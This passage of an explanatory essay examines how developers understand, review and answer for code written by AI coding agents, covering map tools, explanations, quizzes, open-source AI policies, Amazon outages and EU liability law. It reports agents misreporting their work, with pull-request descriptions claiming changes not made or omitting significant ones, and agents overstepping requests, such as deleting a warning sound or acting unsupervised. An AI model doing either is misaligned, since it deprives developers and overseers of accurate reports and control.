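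One participant, a software engineer, asked the agent to make an Android accessibility service "more robust". The agent also deleted a short sound that warned users. The engineer noticed a "-1" in the legend and thought, "what the ..., I didn't remove anything." A line-by-line reviewer might also have spotted the deletion, but would have had to pick it out from all the other changes. A structural test would probably have passed, because removing a sound breaks no rule about dependencies.

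A master's student had asked an agent to split the code of the portfolio website into cleaner modules. The map showed no new or deleted boxes, even at its most detailed level, so the student was already suspicious before running the program and finding that it was broken.

It is unclear what the agent did, because Sahni and colleagues write in one place that the reorganisation broke the code and in another that the agent had probably not carried it out. If the reorganisation broke the code, the agent must have changed something that the map did not show. The student was right to be suspicious, but a developer who expected no structural change might have found the same map reassuring.

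The engineer saw what Murphy and colleagues call a surprise, and the student saw what they call an absence. Both had a clear idea of what the agent should have changed. Rasoi compares two versions of the code and doesn't take these expectations as input, so someone with only a vague idea of the system may just see coloured boxes. Developers could first list what they expect to change, as OpenAI's engineers could do for their packages.

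Other participants used the map to learn about code they didn't know well. A physics student who had inherited a poorly documented simulation traced how data moved between its modules. Another participant, reviewing a colleague's large pull request, looked at its overall shape before choosing which parts to read. The student with the portfolio website, who had largely ignored the agent's output early on, learned from the map that the site had a rendering engine and that it was the source of a bug.

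At the end of the week, 10 of the 12 participants agreed that Rasoi made them more confident in their understanding of the system, but only two agreed that it increased their trust in the agent. The low figure for trust is acceptable, since the map had shown several of them what their agents had got wrong. Eight found Rasoi most useful at particular moments, usually after a large change or a failed bug fix. A team could therefore study such maps at those moments instead of after every edit.

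The ratings are weak evidence that the developers understood more, because people can overestimate their own understanding. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, many participants rated their understanding of generated code as highly as that of their own until they had to find errors in it. The daily questions may also have encouraged people to use Rasoi and to say something good about it. The study had no comparison group, so the engineer might have noticed the missing sound just as quickly in an ordinary list of changed files or in the agent's own summary. A week is also too short to show whether people who use the map still know their system months later.

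The episodes are stronger evidence than the ratings because they concern specific problems that developers noticed through the map. But they don't show how many problems the developers missed. To measure that, researchers could give everyone the same set of agent-made changes, some with planted faults such as a deleted feature or a duplicated routine. They could count how many faults people find with the map, an ordinary diff and a written summary.

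### What the map leaves out

Even an accurate map would not show many faults. Suppose the catering website's owner asks for a reminder email the day before each event, and the agent writes a condition that sends it the day after. The map would mark the notifications component as modified, which is what the owner expects, so the owner would have to read the code or test the reminder with a date to find the mistake. If the agent had also mistakenly changed an existing condition in another component, the map might mark that component too, but it would not show what was wrong.

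C4 diagrams also leave out the order in which things happen. The C4 model's *Frequently asked questions* say that the model covers the static structure of software, and recommend other diagrams for workflows and business processes. If the agent changed the server program to email the customer before saving the order, the map could have the same boxes and arrows as before. A customer might then receive a confirmation for an order that the database failed to store.

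Some participants wanted details the map did not show. The physics student wanted to know how a change to the simulation's mesh would affect later calculations of the magnetic field. An engineer moving a system from one database service to another needed to know which functions still used the old service. Sahni and colleagues conclude that a denser map would not have helped, and that each question needs its own view of the code.

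The map doesn't give reasons either. It can help with the part of Naur's theory about where things are, but not with why someone put them there. A developer who sees that the kitchen summary is gone still needs to know why the kitchen wanted it. Sahni and colleagues suggest that experts could attach such reasons to the map. Written explanations can also supply them, provided someone checks that they are the real reasons.

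### A map beside the chat window

*Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar map against a comparison group and measured what people knew. The map appears next to the chat with the coding agent and groups the code by what it does for users. Modules blink while the agent works on them, and those it has changed stay highlighted until the next request. A separate AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, draws the map and receives the previous version with each update so that it can keep unchanged modules as they were.

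The researchers randomly assigned 16 developers to work with or without the map. Everyone used the same agent to add features to a program that converts plain text into web pages, in three 15-minute tasks that built on one another. The developers then answered nine questions about the code without the agent's help, but with their version of the interface still open.

The map made no clear difference to developers' scores on the features they had built. The median was 6.0 out of 16 with the map and 5.5 without it. Both groups did badly, each earning 44 of a possible 128 points, although all 16 developers had passed every test for every feature. Working code was again poor evidence that the person who requested it understood it.

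The group with the map earned 37 of its 44 points for knowing how components relate to each other and seven for knowing exactly where something is in the code. The group without it earned 27 and 17. Chou and colleagues argue that relationships matter more, because a developer can look up a forgotten location but may have to read several files to work out how parts fit together. This is plausible, but the groups were so small that the difference could be due to chance. The map may also have made locations harder to learn, since it labels modules by function and not by file name.

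The clearest difference was in speed. Developers without the map took a median of 4.5 minutes longer on the later tasks than on the first, while those with it took 0.4 minutes longer. Those with the map may have spent less time working out again how the program was built. The comparison was unplanned and the study looked at many measures, so another study would need to confirm the result. An AI model graded the answers, and no human checked its grades.

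The map did not make its users careful. All eight admitted accepting some changes without really checking them, although they trusted the agent slightly less than the other group did. The map showed affected modules after 19 requests, but users looked into one of those modules before their next request only nine times. They gave nearly all their instructions through the chat, and people in both groups pasted in the task descriptions. They could therefore finish without thinking about which parts of the program a feature would affect, so the map had little chance to help.

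Such a map also might not work for a large system. Chou and colleagues aim for no more than eight modules in the overview, and their tool sends the whole codebase to the AI model in one request. For a product with 500 packages, like the OpenAI team's, each module would have to represent more than 60 packages on average.

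## Explanations, walkthroughs and quizzes for code the developer did not write

Agents can explain much of what a map leaves out. Geoffrey Litt, a design engineer at the software company Notion, has them do this every day. *Understanding is the new bottleneck* (Litt, 2026), the written version of a talk he gave in July, argues that developers should still understand the code their agents write and describes how he tries to do so.

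### Understanding to participate

Litt wants to understand an agent's code in order "to participate" in the project, because a project takes many rounds of work with an agent, and a developer who lacks concepts for thinking about the system will struggle to come up with ideas for the next round. Many people instead want to verify the code, which Litt thinks is a slightly wrong reason. Verification comes down to approving or rejecting the code, and agents are getting better at checking their own work. Willison, who had got lost in projects whose code he did not review, heard Litt's talk and said the phrase "to participate" particularly resonated with him.

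The argument gives developers a reason to understand even code that passes every check, but Litt offers no measure of how much they need to know. The owner of the catering website could ask for text-message reminders without knowing anything about the code. But an owner who knows that the site already stores phone numbers and sends all its emails through one routine can see that reminders would be a small addition, and may think of other uses for that routine. This is close to Naur's third ability, seeing which existing facility a request resembles.

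### Documents, animations and micro-worlds

Litt wrote a set of instructions, called explain-diff, that has an agent turn a finished change into a document. The document first describes how the system worked before, then the goal of the change and the main idea behind it. It then shows the code in a sensible order with explanations in between, whereas an ordinary diff lists the files alphabetically. In his example, an agent makes the garden in a video game look three-dimensional, and the document includes a small model of the garden where readers can drag rocks around and watch the coordinates change. Litt reads the document first to make the diff easier to read, and still reads the diff afterwards.

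In *Linear walkthroughs*, Willison describes a slide-show app that Claude Code wrote for him and whose code he had not read at all. After publishing the code, he realised that he didn't know how it worked, so he had a new session go through all six source files and explain them. He told the agent to insert excerpts with commands that copy text from the files, because a model that retypes code may make mistakes. He reports that he learned a great deal from the result.

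A written explanation is not always enough. In *Interactive explanations*, Willison describes having an agent write a program that generates word clouds. The agent's report mentioned "Archimedean spiral placement", which did not help him much. A walkthrough taught him the code's structure, but he understood the placement only after the agent animated it. The program tries a spot for each word and, if the word would overlap another, moves outward along a spiral and tries again. Willison doesn't think all code needs this much explanation; if a feature only fetches data and outputs it, he would try it out, guess how it works and glance at the code.

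Litt also has agents build "micro-worlds", small programs in which he can operate a system himself. When he moved his website to a framework he did not know, Claude wrote a migration script, but Litt could tell only that it looked about right. He then had Claude build a control panel that let him carry out the move step by step, with the old and new sites side by side. He believes he learned about as much as he would have by doing the move by hand, in much less time. Bainbridge's account of how operators learn gives his claim some support. For teams, Litt recommends that agents write their plans on shared pages where colleagues can discuss them. He admits to being biased, because Notion sells software for this.

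Neither Litt nor Willison has tested these techniques on other people. The nearest evidence comes from trials of simpler explanations. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) reports an experiment with Ivie, a tool that places short explanations next to newly generated code. Programmers answered 90.2% of comprehension questions correctly with Ivie and 65.0% with a chatbot in their editor. The form of an explanation seems to matter, but the experiment did not compare either group with people who read the code without AI help.

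In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, White, Rose and colleagues (2026) did include reading without help. They had 20 students study short Java programs with and without a chatbot, then answer questions without it. Scores were high either way, which left little room for the chatbot to improve them. The students also pressed a button whenever a small device vibrated against their arm or shoulder. They reacted 11.2% more slowly when they had the chatbot, a sign of greater mental effort, although they did not report working harder. Some read the chatbot's explanation instead of the code, so they could learn only what it contained, including any mistakes.

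A trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, summarised in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, had a more encouraging result. Access to an assistant raised scores on later tests taken without it by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had used the assistant to explain concepts, but they had chosen to use it that way, so other differences between them and the rest may account for it.

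Some products have built-in learning modes. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, Claude Code has an Explanatory style that adds short lessons as it works and a Learning style that leaves small but important pieces of code for the developer to write. ChatGPT's study mode asks guiding questions instead of giving direct answers. The review notes that nobody has evaluated whether these modes close the gap in comprehension.

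### A question about old prices

Suppose the catering website's menu page is slow because the site fetches every price from the database for each visitor. An agent adds a cache, a copy of the menu that the site keeps in memory and reuses. The agent explains that the site now keeps the menu for ten minutes, which makes the page faster. The developer can accept this explanation without thinking it through.

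The agent then asks the developer to predict what the code will do. A customer opens the menu at noon, and the site saves a copy. At 12:03 the owner raises the price of a tray of lasagne from $60 to $70. At 12:05 another customer opens the menu and orders a tray. What price does the second customer see, and what do they pay?

The customer sees $60, because the copy is only five minutes old. They pay $70 if the ordering service gets its prices from the database, or the old price of $60 if it uses the copy. A developer who can't answer the question about payment now knows what to look up, and one who can may suggest that the site discard the copy whenever a price changes, which is the kind of contribution Litt has in mind.

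To make the prediction, the developer has to combine the ten-minute rule with knowledge of the ordering service, whereas someone reading a summary only has to find it plausible. A wrong answer exposes a gap that the developer might not have noticed. Answering may also help them remember. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) cites psychological research which found that people retain more when they retrieve knowledge or put it in their own words than when they passively take it in.

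The question has to depend on the particular system. Otherwise the developer may be able to answer it from general knowledge, as perhaps happened with the change questions in the website experiment. A developer who knows how caches work could work out that the menu page would show $60, but not what the customer pays.

### A trial that made novices explain the code

Sankaranarayanan tested whether people who have to explain generated code can repair it later. The 78 participants, who were students and recent graduates of coding courses, had up to 90 minutes to build a web application for choosing university courses. They were in three groups of 26: one had no AI, one used Claude 3.5 Sonnet freely, and one used the same model but had to explain its code. Whenever participants in the third group tried to insert generated code, a window prompted them to explain its causal logic and how it handled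 state updates (changes to the data the application tracks).

A second AI model, GPT-4o, scored each explanation from 1 to 5 and unlocked the code once a score reached 3. An explanation that a function sends data to the database and then changes the display would get a 2. A participant could earn a 3 by explaining that the application waits for the database to confirm before it updates the list of courses, so that the list stays consistent with the database. Participants needed 2.4 attempts on average and received hints after each failed attempt.

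The experimenter then switched off the AI and introduced a bug that stopped the application from waiting for the database, so a course could appear on the screen and then disappear when the user reloaded the page. Participants had 30 minutes to find and fix it.

| | No AI | Free use of AI | AI with required explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for the application | 65.2% | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| Average building time | 88.4 min | 48.2 min | 64.6 min |
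| Repaired the fault | 69.2% | 23.1% | 61.5% |

The explanations added about 16 minutes, and the share of participants who could repair the fault was 38 percentage points higher with them. A rough calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of 14 to 63 points for that difference, so the benefit is probably real but its size is very uncertain.

The test also favoured the group that had to explain. Questions in the window had repeatedly covered how the code handled state updates, and the planted fault was in a state update. Of those in the group who fixed it, 64% said the window was the only reason they knew where to look. The group might have done no better than free users if the fault had been elsewhere, such as in the search function. Sankaranarayanan also concedes that the interruption itself may have helped, whatever participants had to write. The repair came straight after the building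 phase, so the trial does not show how long the advantage would last. Experienced developers might also gain less.

### Quizzes before a merge

Litt's documents end with a five-question quiz about the change. He doesn't send code to colleagues until he can pass the quiz, and he follows the same rule when he reviews theirs. He describes the quiz as a "speed regulator" that stops work with an agent from getting ahead of his understanding.

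Other programmers have automated such rules. *PR Quiz* (dkamm) generates multiple-choice questions when a reviewer approves a pull request, and can block the pull request if the reviewer fails. By default it skips changes of fewer than 100 lines and allows three attempts within ten minutes. *PR Guard* (Mohammad, 2025) instead gives the author of the change three questions and uses an AI model to assess whether the written answers show understanding.

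Quizzes at the point of merging appear to be untested. Sankaranarayanan's trial is the closest, but its participants explained small pieces of code while building, when they could still easily ask for something different. A developer quizzed on a finished 2,000-line change has much more to learn at once and more reason to hurry.

AI models can write accurate quiz questions, at least simple ones. *VibeJam* (2026) had GPT-5.2 write 27 questions about websites that people had built with agents, and a manual check found no factual errors. Users averaged 87.5% on questions about which features their site had, but only 62.5% on which functions its code contained, where guessing would give 50%. Questions about what the code will do are harder to write correctly. People also shouldn't be able to guess the answers from the wording. *(Im)Paired Programming* checked this by having two students answer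 12 questions without seeing the code.

PR Quiz's default settings exclude very short changes, such as the one-line change that would have broken authentication at Anthropic. A developer in a hurry could also paste the questions into a chatbot and learn little. At the pace of OpenAI's team, a five-minute quiz on each pull request would take an engineer nearly six hours a week. A team could limit quizzes to changes that matter to the design, but someone would have to identify those changes.

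### When the explanation is wrong

If an agent misreads the code, its explanation may be clear but wrong, and its quiz may repeat the error. The evidence on how often this happens is indirect. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined the descriptions of 23,247 pull requests from five agents, using a formula that checks, for instance, whether a description is too short for the amount of code and whether the types of file it mentions were changed. The formula flagged 1.7% of the descriptions as clear mismatches, with rates ranging from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

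People sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by type. The most common problem, at 45.4%, was claiming changes that the agent had not made. Another 22.0% left out significant changes. Some of these errors are easy to catch, and Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check first that the diff isn't empty.

The true rate of mismatches is probably somewhat higher than 1.7%, since the formula found only 55% of the clear mismatches in a hand-judged sample. The formula also cannot detect a description that names the right files but misstates what the code does. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) concludes that agents' descriptions generally fit their edits, but it too measured text similarity, so a description that gave the wrong lifetime for a cache would probably score almost as well as a correct one. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found agents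 better than people at describing single commits but worse at summarising a whole pull request, which is what a reviewer usually needs.

Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel tested more directly how well agents understand code in *Code Understanding Is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (October 2026). They generated 6,840 artificial editing tasks, such as deleting functions that a program never calls or passing a new value down a chain of functions. Eight language models without tools did worse as the tasks grew. Six models working as agents in GitHub Copilot were nearly perfect on most tasks, because they could search the code and write small programs to analyse it. Most of these agents did worse only when they had to follow 200 separate instructions.

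The researchers then devised a task that is harder to solve with such tools. Agents received two blocks of code that did nearly the same calculation, and had to move everything the blocks had in common to one shared place. The researchers disguised the common lines by renaming variables, reordering lines or splitting one line into several. Accuracy fell as the blocks grew from 5 to 200 lines. The agents preserved the program's behaviour in over 90% of cases, but often failed to isolate the lines that really differed. They improved most when the researchers stopped renaming variables, which suggests that they judged code partly by its variable names.

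Balepur and colleagues tested edits, not explanations, so their results don't show that agents explain code badly. The task was also hard partly because agents had to find the most compact solution, and they did much better when told that exactly one line differed. The agents included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and stronger models have appeared since. On real programming tasks, agents that took more steps to read and analyse code failed slightly more often, but the link was weak, and they may have read more because they were already stuck.

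An agent can misread code even when it tries to explain its work honestly and follows its maker's published guidance on model behaviour, such as OpenAI's formal framework, the Model Spec (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). A developer therefore needs some check that does not rely on the agent's account. Willison's copied excerpts guarantee that the quoted code is real, but the text around them could be wrong.

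A misleading comment in the catering website's cache shows how a prediction can provide such a check:

```typescript
const maxAge = 600; // ten minutes
if (Date.now() - savedAt < maxAge) return savedMenu;
```

Ten minutes is 600 seconds, but `Date.now()` returns milliseconds, so the site stops using its copy after 0.6 seconds. An agent that relied on the comment would describe a ten-minute cache and accept $60 as the price on the menu page at 12:05. The developer would pass the quiz with a false belief. If the developer changed the price on a test copy of the site and opened the menu two minutes later, the page would show $70. That would mean either the explanation or the developer's understanding of it was wrong, which is a good reason to read those two lines.

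## Who answers for code that no person has read

When a software change does harm, people ask who is accountable. They may mean who approved the change, who can explain what went wrong, or who is legally liable for the damage. These can be three different people or companies, and sometimes nobody can explain the failure.

Suppose the agent changes the catering website's payment code to retry when the card company is slow to reply. Maya, the site's only developer, sees that the tests pass and approves the change after a minute. Later, the card company's replies are slow, and a customer who ordered lunch for $840 pays $1,680. The business owes the customer a refund whether or not Maya can explain the error. The project's history shows that she approved the change, but she can't tell the customer why it happened or whether it could happen again, and she doesn't know how many other people paid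 twice.

### Two open-source projects that require reading

LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers, and the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, both accept code from outside contributors. Both have written rules about AI that make a human responsible for the code.

LLVM's policy lets contributors use any AI tools they like, but they must read and review all generated code before asking anyone else to review it. The contributor is always the author and is fully accountable. Contributors should be able to answer questions about their work and should label contributions that contain a lot of generated content. Agents may not act in the project's online spaces without human approval. LLVM also forbids using AI on tasks labelled as good first issues, because newcomers are supposed to learn the codebase by doing them.

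LLVM adopted the policy after a rise during 2025 in what its *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* calls "nuisance contributions." An agent can produce a patch in minutes that takes a volunteer hours to review. According to It's FOSS, a Linux news site, an early draft would have limited newcomers to 150 lines of code, not counting tests. A later draft replaced vague clauses about "owning the contribution" with explicit duties to review it and answer questions. The new wording is much stricter, because Maya could have met the old one by truthfully saying that she owned the payment change. KiCad, a circuit-design software project, has nearly the same rule in its *Tool-Generated Content Policy*.

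The Linux kernel also requires a signature. Each patch has a "Signed-off-by" line, in which a person certifies that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add this line. The signature covers licensing and doesn't show that the signer understands the code, but the same document makes the submitter responsible for reviewing all AI-generated code and for the whole contribution. The documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* adds that contributors must understand and be able to defend everything they submit, and should not submit the code if they can't.

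| | LLVM | Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Contributors must read and review all generated code | Submitters are responsible for reviewing all generated code |
| Understanding | Contributors should be able to answer questions | Submitters must understand and be able to defend everything |
| Disclosure | A label on substantial generated content | An account of the tools and how the submitter used them |
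| Signature | None specific to AI | A "Signed-off-by" line that only a human may add |
| Enforcement | A standard reply asking for justification, an "extractive" label, and finally a locked conversation | Maintainers may reject the work without detailed review |

Reviewers on either project can only find out whether a contributor has read the code by asking questions. LWN, a news site for Linux developers, reports that David Hildenbrand, who took part in the kernel debate, worried that contributors would pass his questions to the tool that wrote the patch. Another participant, Mark Brown, was concerned that people would use such tools without saying so, whatever the rules were. Sasha Levin, who pushed for a written policy at the kernel's 2025 Maintainers Summit, promised to draft one but did not commit to enforcing it, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But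 With Strings Attached* (2026).

The rules still have some force because maintainers can reject contributions. They do not have to prove that a contributor did not read the code, since a poor answer to a question about it is reason enough. A company that depends on its own agents' output has more reason to accept a doubtful change. The rules also limit the pace of work, since no contributor could have read the whole Bun translation in the eleven days that agents took to produce it.

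### The kernel's short-lived AI tag

The kernel's first written rules also required an "Assisted-by" tag that named the AI model. In July 2026, Brauner (2026) proposed shortening it to "Assisted-by: LLM", because naming models gave their makers free advertising and added little useful information. Jeff Layton wanted to drop the tag altogether, arguing that not everyone used it and nobody was sure why the project collected the information. In reply, Pinchart (2026) pointed out that the kernel's other guidelines would still call for contributors to disclose their tools.

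The short form was in place by September, and by early November the Linux kernel documentation no longer had the section on tags. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes LWN's report that maintainers still want to know how a contributor created a patch, although headlines such as Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) suggest that disclosure is over. The maintainers suggested putting this information in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches, and leaving it out of the permanent changelog.

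LPAR objects that it will be hard to tell whether serious defects came from generated code. That is a loss for anyone who wants to compare generated code with human-written code, although a tag that many people left out would not have allowed a reliable comparison. The change does not reduce anyone's responsibility, since the tag named a tool and the person's signature remains. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that Torvalds, who leads the project, opposes banning AI coding tools.

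### Amazon's disputed approval rule

In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon would require more senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Rogelberg (2026) repeats the report in *‘Proceed with caution’* and includes Amazon's statement that no such requirement exists. The requirement is therefore unconfirmed, but the outages behind the report did happen.

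*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week. During the worst, shoppers spent six hours unable to check out, open their accounts or see prices. An internal document for a meeting about the incidents originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025. Someone deleted the reference before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions.

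Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon adds that its systems let the mistake affect more than it should have. If this account is right, requiring a senior engineer to read AI-written code would not have prevented any of the outages. But someone who knew the system might have noticed that the advice was out of date.

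NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a different Amazon measure, temporary safety practices for about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, wrote that these would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the retail business. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* gives their length as 90 days. According to a news digest, Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*, Amazon traced some failures to missing or bypassed rules requiring two people to authorise a change. These measures depend on how much harm a failure could do, which is probably a better basis for extra checks than the engineer's seniority or whether AI helped.

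Amazon had already faced a similar dispute over its cloud business, AWS. In December 2025, a disruption involving Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, affected a service in one region. A senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", The Stack reports. Amazon blamed a user error in configuring access controls, which it said could have happened with any tool, according to GeekWire. Both accounts may be true, since an employee can be responsible for giving an agent too much access even if nobody knew what the agent would do with it.

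Even if Amazon had introduced senior approval, it might not have achieved much. Suppose a senior engineer has six junior colleagues who each submit five AI-assisted changes a day. Reviewing each change for 15 minutes would take seven and a half hours. The senior engineer would have to do little else, slow everyone down, or approve most changes after a glance. Amazon's top security engineer has similarly argued that human approval breaks down under repetition because people are not consistent, according to a local news article, *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026).

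### Liability for unread software

Stanford Law School's analysis of StrongDM's method, in which no person reviews the code, identifies three gaps. The first is liability. If an access system fails because of an error no one saw, it is unclear whether the engineers who designed the process, the provider of the AI model or the company that sold the product should pay.

The second gap is disclosure. A vendor could truthfully tell a customer that agents wrote the software and other agents tested it against imitations of the customer's services, but the customer would have no accepted way to decide whether that was good enough.

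The third gap is in contracts. Vendors still sell software that nobody has reviewed "as is", with the same disclaimers they used when engineers wrote and reviewed every line. The analysis suggests that a confident vendor could instead offer a warranty tied to its test scores. But insurers have no category for such software, and investors might see the warranty as an unnecessary liability.

The points about disclosure and contracts are convincing, but the claim that existing legal frameworks assume someone looked at the work is too broad. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, makes no such assumption. It treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or over the internet, but exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

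Under the directive, an injured person has to prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. They do not have to prove that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

Suppose a company sells an oven with control software that agents wrote. One change disables the temperature cut-off under rare conditions, and a fire damages a customer's kitchen. If the customer proves the defect, the damage and the link between them, the company is normally liable, whether five engineers studied the change or nobody read it.

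Whether developers have read and understood the code can still affect the outcome of a case. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company does not comply. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The company may rebut these presumptions, but will find this hard if nobody there can explain the software.

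Companies have a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. It depends on the knowledge available at the time rather than on what the company knew, so a company could not escape liability by pointing out that none of its engineers had looked at the code.

The directive covers death, injury, property damage and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. It does not cover purely financial losses, so Maya's customer would need other law to recover the second $840. It also compensates only individuals. StrongDM's customers are businesses, whose claims would depend largely on the contracts that Stanford Law School criticises. A company cannot use such a contract to exclude its liability under the directive to an injured individual. In a negligence case, by contrast, a court asks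 whether the company took reasonable care, and a decision not to read safety-critical code could count against it.

### Accepting responsibility without full understanding

Legal liability usually falls on the company, but engineers still have to decide what they are willing to answer for. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026) reports a 90-minute discussion of this question among 22 practitioners and academics at a software conference in July 2026. The group agreed that a human must always be accountable. One participant insisted that the explanation for a failure should never be "the AI did it". Another, speaking from a legal perspective, wanted "one human who is accountable and who I can punish".

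Participants did not think this person had to understand everything. One would accept things they did not fully understand if they could estimate that a failure would do only limited damage. Another thought that not knowing a component's internals did not reduce their responsibility, as long as the component was contained and they could measure its properties from outside. The group's rule was to base human oversight on criticality, which one participant defined as uncertainty combined with the cost of change. Osmani similarly advises considering how hard a change is to check and to undo.

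The owner of the catering website might reasonably apply this to the component that shrinks photographs of dishes. If it fails, the menu looks bad until someone restores the old version. But this is only safe if the component can't break other parts of the site. If it also fills the server's disk with temporary files, the site may stop accepting orders. An engineer who chooses not to learn how a component works still needs to know what it shares with the rest of the system.

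Participants were less sure about large systems. One predicted that people would not accept a single person answering for a huge system that AI manages. Either the company that supplies the AI would have to pay for damage, or the operator would need enough staff to oversee the system properly. The group did not choose between these options.

These opinions come from people who were unusually interested in software architecture. Of the 18 who returned a questionnaire, 12 were academics and 5 used AI tools only occasionally. The researchers did not record who made each remark, so the report does not show how many participants shared a view.

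### Whether approval is more than a formality

Van Heesch and colleagues warn of "fly-by approval". When agents often ask for confirmation, people get used to consenting without thinking, much as they dismiss cookie notices. This is the researchers' interpretation, and they did not measure how often it happens. But it is consistent with the LeadDev survey, in which far more respondents reported routinely reviewing generated code than felt very confident that they understood it.

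The usual reply is that managers have always answered for work they did not inspect. Several participants in the focus group compared AI to a subcontractor, and one said that using it was the same as outsourcing the software. On this view, a human approver at Anthropic who looks closely at only some changes is like the head of an engineering department, whom nobody expects to read every line.

The comparison is fair in that managers can be responsible for a process without knowing every result. But it has the same weakness as Lopopolo's comparison of himself to a technical lead, because a manager can usually ask the person who did the work. An agent also has nothing at stake, unlike a subcontractor, who has a contract and a reputation to protect. Unless someone else has studied the code, the approver is the only person others can ask about it.

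Managers also usually have some control over the conditions of the work, since they can hire people, add checks or move a deadline. An engineer whose employer expects dozens of approvals a day may have no such control, and it would be unfair to hold that engineer responsible for everything in the approved code. Much of the responsibility belongs to whoever set the pace and chose the checks. One participant in the focus group said similarly that when people build applications without thinking about architecture, "whoever did the harness, did the architecture". The harness is the set of instructions and checks that govern the agents.

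A company could test how effective its approvals are. It could occasionally submit a harmless change with a planted fault to a test copy of its system, without warning the approver, and count how many of these faults approvers stop. It could also ask approvers to explain a few changes they approved the week before. If most could neither stop the faults nor explain the changes, the company would still have a record of who approved each change, but it would need other people or other checks to find faults and explain failures.
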